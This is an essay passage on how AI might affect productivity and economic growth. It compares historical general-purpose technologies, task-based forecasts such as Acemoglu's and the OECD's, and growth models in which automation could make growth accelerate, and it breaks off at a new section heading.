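David's story about factories suggests why productivity might look weak just as a new technology is spreading. Firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and rewrite software before the technology is much use. This work is an investment, since its benefits come later, but national accounts record most of its costs without recording the asset it creates.

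*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how reorganising around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the business around the technology. Recorded output falls to 90 while the workforce stays the same, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. The ten are producing a better-organised firm, but the statistics don't count that as output. Two years later they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 115 units. Productivity now seems to have jumped by 28%, because the statistics attribute none of the increase to the earlier investment. Measured productivity first dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. If firms invested in reorganisation at a steady rate, the two errors would tend to cancel out. The curve appears when this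 kind of investment surges and then levels off.

"The Productivity J-Curve" found that US TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017, after adjusting for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software. Software accounted for most of the difference. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. These estimates imply that adjusted TFP grew about 4% more than official TFP over the 13 years, which would add only 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Official statistics therefore missed a good deal of computers' contribution to productivity, but this does little to explain the slowdown after 2004.

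The J-curve mostly makes productivity figures less informative about a technology in its early years, because a dip could come from a technology that will eventually raise productivity or from one that never will. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as whether firms are reorganising their work and whether those that have are outperforming the rest. In 1999, David and Wright thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but they denied that it showed a productivity surge was inevitable.

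### The industrial revolution as a whole

By Crafts's estimates, output per worker in Britain hardly grew from 1760 to 1780. It grew by about 0.4% a year over the next 50 years, and by more than 1% a year from 1831 to 1873. This was a growth effect, because the growth rate itself rose.

Steam supplied only about a twentieth of the growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and only about a third even at its peak. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. Kishtainy describes this as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. On this view, society had become better at inventing things, and the steam engine was one result, with others to follow.

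Growth rates only partly show how much life changed. Muehlhauser charted six measures for Open Philanthropy: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. For most of recorded history the lines are nearly flat. The Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population, all appear as small changes compared with what happened after the industrial revolution.

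The charts show that something unlike anything before it began around 1800, but they are weaker evidence that the electrical and digital revolutions were much smaller than the industrial revolution. Most of the rise in life expectancy and income came in the twentieth century, when electricity, vaccines and computers were helping to produce it. A technology that keeps a line rising at the same pace leaves no visible bend, even if the line would have flattened without it, so the charts can't show how much each technology contributed.

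### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Electric lighting, electric motors and the industrial revolution had different kinds of effect on growth, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, offer a useful way to sort them. The paper's four economists work at the Federal Reserve and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They distinguish three kinds of invention:

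- A *light bulb* has only a level effect, raising productivity growth until everyone has one.
- A *dynamo* is a general-purpose technology. Each invention that it prompts has its own light-bulb effect, and as these overlap, the boost to growth lasts longer.
- A *microscope* makes research more productive, so it helps people invent everything else.

Steam engines, electric motors and computers are all general-purpose technologies, but their boosts to growth faded. The boost from electric motors in American factories faded within about a decade, as did the boost from computers. The industrial revolution is the only case here in which growth rose and stayed higher, and if Crafts is right, it was a large-scale improvement in how people make discoveries and inventions.

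A technology that improves research won't necessarily have a large effect on growth. The microscope was invaluable to biology and medicine, yet nobody credits it alone with changing the growth rate of the world economy. A single improvement in research tools may raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, as a single increase in research resources does in the model by Korinek and colleagues.

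Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their evidence includes patents, discussions of AI on company earnings calls, and case studies in finance, health care and electricity generation. This is good evidence that AI has the characteristics of both, but it gives little indication of how large the effect will be. *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold that AI will actually make workers more productive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on an interim version of the paper, in which the most likely forecast was "a noteworthy contribution" to the *level* of labour productivity. Baily and colleagues thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and that the main obstacle was getting firms to adopt the technology.

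### A century and a half of 2% growth

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that US income per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, people become about 20 times richer over the whole period. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet, which are among the most important technologies in history, all arrived during those years, and the long-run growth rate after each was about the same as before.

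Someone could reasonably conclude that AI will be the next technology in this series. The gains from any technology eventually run out, so an economy needs a steady supply of new technologies to keep growing at its usual rate. Kishtainy cites the economist Robert Gordon's argument that innovations such as electric lighting and running water were easy gains and that few of these remain. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at 2%. Baily and colleagues also allow that generative AI may matter no more than earlier advances in information technology, which are already part of the growth trend.

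This is a strong argument against inferring faster growth from AI's importance alone. It is much less convincing if AI can eventually learn new jobs as readily as old ones, because AI would then add to the supply of labour, which earlier technologies could not do. Looms, motors and computers replaced people at particular tasks, but human labour was still essential, and people moved to other work, often in jobs that had not existed before. Kishtainy's examples include telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers.

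In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Garfinkel argues that AI is beginning to look like a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because there are many obstacles to using them. If AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, however, he thinks the closest comparisons are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

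Jones, who has done much to draw attention to the 2% regularity, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would make growth accelerate. But he expects weak links, the essential tasks that machines still cannot do, to delay the acceleration. Kishtainy is more doubtful. He cites tests that the economist William Nordhaus devised for whether an economy is approaching runaway growth, and the economy was far from meeting most of them. Much of the economy is also physical, and AI would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and comforting crying toddlers before it could take over completely.

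That objection is a reason to expect automation to be slower and less complete, but not a reason to expect growth to stay at 2%, because growth could rise a long way before machines took over jobs like cutting hair. The main disagreement is about whether AI can replace human labour in general. No earlier technology came close to doing so, so the 150-year record cannot settle the question.

### Reasoning from a handful of cases

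With so few examples, it is easy to see a trend that isn't there. The delay before a technology's main effect on productivity was about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971. Kishtainy expects AI's effects to arrive faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies if computers are any guide. He may well be right, since AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already have. But the delays depend on the starting dates chosen. Steam's delay would be nearly 140 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine. AI's delay could be counted from the first programs of the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

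Counting general-purpose technologies gives a rough sense of how often they transform growth. Baily and colleagues list 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Domestication belongs to the agricultural revolution, and the factory system and the steam engine belong to the industrial one. Most of the other 13, including writing, iron, printing and the computer, had enormous effects but did not bring about a change on that scale. If all we knew about AI was that it belonged on the list, we should probably expect it to resemble the majority. But a different list would give different odds, and David and Wright complain that lists like this have become so long that history may not have room for so many separate revolutions.

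Steady growth in the past is also weaker evidence of steady growth in the future than it looks. A British economist in 1780 with good figures for the previous 20 years would have seen output per worker barely growing. Centuries of slow growth would have supported a forecast of more of the same, and that forecast would have been wrong within a lifetime. But people remember 1780 because of what came next, and nobody has a list of the many other moments when someone might have predicted a great acceleration and nothing happened.

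Karnofsky is right that we can't dismiss another great transition as unprecedented. But very important technologies have arrived without changing the long-run growth rate, and firms have usually needed decades to reorganise around them, so impressive inventions alone don't show that another transition is coming.

Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, long before most of them had happened. This is a guess that can't be tested. In 1810, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. If he is right, people who waited for a clear effect in the growth statistics before trying to steer the industrial revolution would have started decades too late.

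## Estimates built up from the tasks AI can already do

We can't tell from history which past technology AI will resemble, so many economists start from the work AI already does, which they can observe. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI could speed up, how much of that work firms would find worth handing over, and how much money this would save, then multiply the three. Most of the low and middle forecasts of AI's impact come from some version of this method. The results differ about tenfold because economists disagree about the inputs.

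### From cheaper tasks to national output

Suppose a firm spends $10 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The firm saves $2 and can make the same product for $98, so its productivity rises by about 2%. That is bookkeeping's share of its costs times the saving. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this to a whole economy:

gain in TFP = share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

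*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to AI. The theorem is convenient because it lets economists estimate the gain without predicting how the rest of the economy will adjust. When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms may do more of it, hire fewer clerks and spend the savings elsewhere. But if workers and money were already in their most valuable uses, moving a few of them gains almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain is the direct saving on bookkeeping.

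That reasoning holds only if markets work reasonably well. If a monopoly or a tax has kept too few people in an industry, AI brings an extra gain if it draws more people in and an extra loss if it pushes people out.

The theorem also holds only for small changes. Suppose a firm spends $10 of its $100 in costs on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping free. If the firm has no use for extra bookkeeping, it saves $10 and can make about 11% more for the same money. If it can use free bookkeeping in place of some of its other $90 of costs, it gains more, perhaps far more, and the theorem gives no way to work out how much. So for large savings, the formula's estimate is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

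### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), splits each half of the formula in two, which gives four inputs:

- *Exposure, 19.9%.* This is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. It rests on work by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who rated job tasks one by one for what a large language model could do with them.
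- *Worth automating, 23%.* Using AI has to pay for itself. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that it would do so for 23% of the tasks that computer vision could take over in US firms.
- *Labour saving, 27%.* This is the average of a 40% gain in an experiment on professional writing and a 14% gain among customer-service agents who had an AI assistant.
- *Labour share, 57%.* Wages are only part of what a task costs, and Acemoglu assumes that AI saves nothing on the office or the computer.

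The first two inputs multiply to 4.6% of GDP, and the other two to a cost saving of 15.4%. Multiplying these two results gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7% after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 0.71% in Acemoglu's draft is a total for the decade, though people often misread it as an annual figure. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explained the distinction, and the blogger thought 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to below 0.55% because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expected smaller gains on work that depends heavily on context.

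In the published version, the ceiling is 0.66%, according to *AI and the euro area economy*, a speech by European Central Bank executive board member Lane (2026). MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* cites the same paper for a rise in GDP of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. The two estimates are compatible because the GDP figure also includes the effect of extra investment.

### Changing one input at a time

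Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs, one by one, shows where the difference comes from:

| Step | Exposure | Worth automating | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
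| Raise exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 2.1% |
| Raise the share worth automating | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 4.6% |
| Raise the labour saving | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

The estimate in the last row is 0.68 percentage points a year. The higher exposure figure triples the result, the higher share worth automating roughly doubles it, and the larger labour saving raises it by about half.

Exposure is the biggest source of the gap and also the hardest to settle. The 60% comes from research that compares the abilities a job requires with those AI has, rather than rating tasks one at a time. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it is not a share of GDP, but they expect the GDP share to be similar. The figure looks too high to me because it counts jobs in which AI is relevant but not much help. A manager, for example, may rely all day on abilities that AI has and still save little time by using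 it.

Acemoglu's 19.9% is probably too low because of how he read a scale from Eloundou and colleagues. They sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do (none, up to half, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all). To make comparisons easier, they also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), Acemoglu took these scores for percentages of the work. He therefore treated the middle group as tasks AI could only half do, which put them below his cut-off. Using the original definitions, Arnon got 40% of GDP. That change alone would double Acemoglu's result to 1.4%.

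The share worth automating is easier to judge. Acemoglu's 23% is the share of exposed tasks worth automating at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get any cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that roughly half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after ten years if costs fell by about a fifth each year, and about 80% if costs halved each year. Aghion and Bunel used the first estimate because computing costs had been falling by 22% a year. These estimates are for computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models, but assuming some fall in price is much safer than assuming none.

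Aghion and Bunel use higher figures for the labour saving than Acemoglu does. They include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. They also use the 25% gain that customer-service agents reached after a few months, instead of the 14% from the first month. The later figure is surely the better guide to a decade of use, but the programming result may not carry over to ordinary software work.

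Combining Arnon's exposure with Aghion and Bunel's share worth automating gives a ten-year gain of 3.1% with the lower labour saving and 4.6% with the higher one. That is 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year, well above Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. Aghion and Bunel's full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes that range as 0.5 to 1.3, which does not match the original.

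### What other institutions have estimated

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a series of these estimates. The first, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), used a model that follows gains through the supply links between industries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues) then extended the work from the United States to the rest of the G7.

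The OECD economists forecast how many firms will use AI in their core business, rather than which tasks are worth automating. Their slow path follows the spread of electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the fast one mobile phones. On these paths, between 30% and about 60% of American firms would use AI this way by 2034. The economists assume a gain of 30% on exposed tasks and count all of it as TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes early also frees the desk and the computer. Acemoglu would count only 57% of the same gain, so this choice alone makes the OECD result about 1.75 times as large.

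The European Central Bank (ECB) has published two sets of figures. *AI can boost productivity* (Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and colleagues, 2025) estimated gains for the euro area, then reduced them to allow for countries that are less prepared to adopt AI. Lane's speech presented newer scenarios from ECB staff, in which the differences depend mostly on how quickly AI is adopted. Lane also cites the best-known early forecast, from Goldman Sachs in March 2023.

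| Estimate | Date | Country | Horizon | Measure | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, cited by Lane | March 2023 | United States | Ten years | Labour productivity | About 1.5 |
| Acemoglu | Draft 2024, published 2025 | United States | Ten years | TFP | About 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Advanced economies | Ten years | TFP | 0.68 |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | November 2024 | United States | Ten years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
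| The same | November 2024 | United States | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| ECB, Bergeaud and colleagues | March 2025 | Euro area | Ten years | Productivity, type not specified | 0.35, or 0.29 after the reduction |
| Penn Wharton, Arnon | September 2025 | United States | To 2035 | TFP | About 0.15 on average |
| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | United States and United Kingdom | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
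| The same | 2025 | Italy and Japan | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
| ECB staff, in Lane | March 2026 | Euro area | Ten years | TFP | 0.2 with slow adoption, 0.3–0.4 with fast |

The measures in the table can't be compared directly, but dividing a TFP figure by labour's 60% share of income roughly converts it to labour productivity. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 becomes about 1.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth, which is within the OECD's range for the United States, while Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes about 0.12.

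Ten-year totals can be mistaken for annual rates too. Goldman Sachs also forecast a 7% rise in *world GDP* over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. The Star's *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) sounds sensational, but Lane was describing a total gain of 1.5 to just over 4 points over the decade, in line with the ECB's modest annual figures.

Estimates differ between countries mainly because countries have different mixes of industries. In finance, software and professional services, between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed to AI, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy but about 15% of Japan's, Italy's or Germany's.

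An annual average also hides when the gains arrive. Arnon estimates that AI contributes only 0.01 percentage points to US TFP growth in 2025, and projects that this contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades as firms run out of new places to use AI. After that, AI keeps adding just under 0.04 points a year because it enlarges the industries whose productivity was already growing fastest. In this projection, AI makes TFP 1.5% higher in 2035 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

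The economist Jonathan Haskel and his colleagues reached a similar estimate by a different method, extrapolating from past investment in software, data and similar assets and from how much that investment had added to growth. Their central estimate, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, is up to one extra percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, although this method also assumes that AI will behave like earlier software.

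### What the multiplication leaves out

All of these calculations start from a list of tasks that people do now, so they leave out any gains from new products or new kinds of work that AI makes possible. Arnon names this as a limitation, along with the omission of changes in quality, which could be positive or negative.

The formula also leaves out research. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's help in producing ideas to raise growth permanently, but they do not estimate by how much. They also note that although an AI system can propose millions of new materials, somebody still has to test them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy and then setting aside the most important ones almost at once. This is a fair criticism of the scope of his conclusion, but it does not show that what he did calculate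 is wrong.

Some omissions could instead make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI needs could keep out new competitors. They think something similar may have helped end the productivity boom of the late 1990s.

### How old the inputs are

The OECD's exposure ratings describe what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software built around them. Acemoglu and Arnon base their figures on the same ratings. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object that low estimates consider only models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They cite a framework that grades AI against human abilities in ten areas, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. They also estimate that the length of the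 tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a model from late 2026 could handle tasks more than 80 times as long as GPT-4 could. The best systems now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Better language models may change the exposure figure less than one would expect. When Arnon widened the definition to include tasks of which AI could do less than half, exposure rose from 40% to 48%, and the gain by 2075 rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. Much of the remaining work is physical, so a model that writes better code would do little to automate it. Only 9% of the work in construction jobs is exposed, and less than 3% in jobs cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds.

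The labour saving is probably more out of date, because the experiments behind it measured people who used an AI assistant but still did most of the job themselves. When an AI agent does the whole job, a person only has to set the task and check the result. With an illustrative saving of 80% and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs unchanged, TFP would rise by 13.7% over ten years, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. That is twice their estimate, and the formula probably understates the gain when savings are this large.

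Adoption has also been faster than some of the scenarios assume. In the ECB's slow case, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, but Lane reports that 40% of euro-area employees already did so in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes later ECB research in which 48.8% of workers said they used AI and saved time with it. The time saved came to about 3.8% of all working hours. If workers turned all of it into extra output, TFP would already be about 2% higher, three times Acemoglu's total for the decade. But they may not, and people sometimes misjudge how much time they save. Lane also notes that only 7% of euro-area firms use AI significantly, so most of this use is still shallow.

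Some of the economists have raised their estimates. The OECD group's range for TFP growth was 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in November 2024. By spring 2025 it was 0.3 to 0.7 for the United States (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*). A late 2025 revision of "Miracle or Myth?" gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2025), so the top of the range rose by half in about a year. The G7 paper updated its adoption figures but kept the exposure ratings from 2023, so it accounts for faster uptake but not for much more capable systems. Acemoglu's ceiling, however, fell slightly between draft and publication.

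### An internet-sized impact, on one condition

Most of these estimates fall within the internet-sized category, which runs up to about one extra percentage point of growth a year for a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is far below the top of that range, while Aghion and Bunel's, Goldman Sachs's and the highest OECD scenarios are at the top or slightly above it. For comparison, Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that information technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom.

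The gains are also temporary, like those of the internet. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, and Arnon estimates only a tiny lasting effect. Even the modest, computer-like scenario in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* has a larger long-run effect. In that scenario, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, whereas without AI its growth would slow to 1.8% by 2100.

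The condition is that AI keeps making a fixed list of existing tasks cheaper, as the formula describes. The calculation assumes this and does not test it. If every task in the economy were exposed and worth automating, with a labour saving of 40%, the formula would give a TFP gain of 23% over ten years, or about two percentage points a year, and then growth would return to normal. No choice of inputs can produce a lasting acceleration, because the method leaves out machines that do research or add to the labour force. A low estimate is therefore good evidence about the assistants of 2023 and 2024, but it is not evidence against a much larger impact from systems that can replace most human labour.

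## Growth models in which AI can do most work

The task-based estimates cover a single round of savings on work that people do now. Growth models follow the economy for decades, as machines take over more of the work and the extra output pays for more machines. Depending on their inputs, these models can produce almost any result. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents one simulation in which US growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075 and another in which income becomes infinite before 2060. The two use the same equations and differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

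### How growth could feed on itself

A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its second oven and almost nothing from its twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. Whole economies have the same problem. If labour earns 60% of income, the usual textbook formula implies that doubling all the machines, with the same number of workers, raises output by only about 32%. But if machines could also do the bakers' work, twice as many machines would make twice as much bread. In an economy like that:

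growth of output = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with 20% of output going into investment, 5% of machines wearing out each year and $2.50 of machines for every dollar of yearly output, so each dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year. With those numbers, an economy run entirely by machines would grow by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is hardly an explosion. For faster growth, people would have to invest more or the machines would have to keep getting better. Investing 40% of output would raise growth to 11%. If people went on investing 20% but the machines improved by 5% a year, growth would start at 8% (the original 3% plus the 5% improvement) and then climb by itself:

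| Years after full automation | Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | 8% |
| 10 | $0.65 | 13% |
| 20 | $1.06 | 21% |
| 30 | $1.73 | 35% |

If people still had to do the work that earns 60% of income, the same 5% improvement would lead to steady growth of about 3.3% a year.

Machines improve because people do research, and research is work too. If machines could do it, extra output would also speed up improvement, and the 5% in the example would rise. People most often discuss AI doing AI research, but automated research on batteries or robots would feed back in the same way.

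Aghion, Jones and Jones set out much of this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. In their model, growth can explode if AI completely takes over both production and research, though bottlenecks may limit growth. Trammell and Korinek surveyed models of this kind, and their definition of transformative AI is based on the same mechanism.

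Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), weighed the case for the feedback against what could stop it. Part of the case is that every factory can use the same idea, such as a better battery design. An economy with twice as many workers and machines therefore produces more than twice as much, because it has twice the capacity and also better designs. This has not led to runaway growth in modern economies, since richer people have not had more children. But a richer economy could buy more AI workers.

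Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the case for explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, the pace of automation and the difficulty of aligning AI systems. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not yet warranted.

Moll and Imas (2026), who have bet against explosive growth, point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that a textbook model with harmless-looking numbers can produce it within a few years. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, because they doubt that the real economy will behave as the models assume.

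### Weak links

Suppose a journey takes ten hours, nine on a train and one on foot. If the train ride became instantaneous, the journey would still take an hour because of the walk, which is the weak link. The traveller's average speed would be ten times as high, and no further improvement to the train could raise it.

Economists describe how much weak links matter with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential. When it is 0.5, the economy works like the journey, and making a share *s* of it free multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Here *s* is those tasks' share of GDP, which may be very different from their share in a list of tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Making half the economy free would double output,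 and making 90% of it free would multiply it by ten.

For other elasticities, written σ, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − *s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ). The results vary enormously:

| Share of GDP made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
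| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, making even a single task free would make output infinite. Calculators made arithmetic almost free without causing an enormous rise in output, so an elasticity below one seems right for the economy as a whole.

Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We should expect this when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because computing becomes so cheap that total spending on it falls and the money goes to whatever is still scarce.

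The exact elasticity is harder to establish. Most of the studies Jones and Tonetti cite estimate how easily capital replaces labour, and their results run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include firms handing tasks over to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for their March 2026 draft. That is reasonable, but the table shows that the gain is sensitive to this choice. If AI made half the economy free, the gain would be 35% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100% with an elasticity of 0.5.

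The formula also probably understates the gains, because it leaves the output of every other task unchanged, as if people whose work AI takes over did nothing afterwards. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI does everything a remote worker with a computer can do, which they put at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a rise in GDP of just under 19%. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, I calculate a gain of about 48%. Many of them couldn't, at least not quickly, but people do change jobs over a few decades, and Jones and Tonetti's full simulations allow for this.

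### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much of past growth came from automation. For this they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Official statistics don't record that, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each one machines were doing in each decade. By these estimates, the machines' share in US private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

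In this framework, switching a task from a person to a machine does not itself raise productivity. A firm makes the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the person, so at that moment it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. A graduate today is probably not much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs.

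They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. The tasks done by machines would have become very cheap and made up a shrinking share of the economy, while the tasks people still did would have held back growth.

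The 87% depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1 it becomes 57%, and with 0.5 it becomes 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The result is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are. Until they do, the direction of the finding is much more believable than its size.

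### Two futures from one model

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on new ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. New ideas also get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy has to spend eight times as much on research to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

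They run the model with two settings. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. In the other, AI makes machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead has been 9.5 points.

If historical trends continue, the effect is small for a long time. In the March draft, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show growth rising slightly faster and eventually passing 3%.

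If machines everywhere improve like computers, growth in the March draft starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the May slides, it starts at 4.7% and reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of the paper, gives 2040 as the date for the 13% figure. The faster path has an impact at least as large as the industrial revolution's by every measure used so far, within a working lifetime.

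Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that combines how much new ideas raise output with how many new ideas the extra output makes possible. If the number is above one, the feedback more than sustains itself and growth explodes. It is 2.06 in the computer setting and 0.95 in the historical setting, so the "slow" historical economy falls just short of exploding. Its growth rate would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

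Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the result depends on the number in the previous paragraph. In the historical setting, these three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. So for the rest of this century, whether some tasks will always need a person matters much less than how fast machines take over the other tasks.

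The figures have changed a good deal between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points a year or more, and output in the historical setting was 4% higher by 2040. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before explosive growth and infinite income in about two centuries. The mid-2026 version that Bayesian Investor discusses uses an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity should slow growth, yet the fast path became faster, so other inputs evidently also changed. The latest version, which Jones and Tonetti published through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, keeps the subtitle "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion".

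Jones (2026) is more cautious about the long-run result, writing in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal essay on AI and the economy, that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. A note on the essay discloses that Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished writing the essay.

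### GATE and fast growth from partial automation

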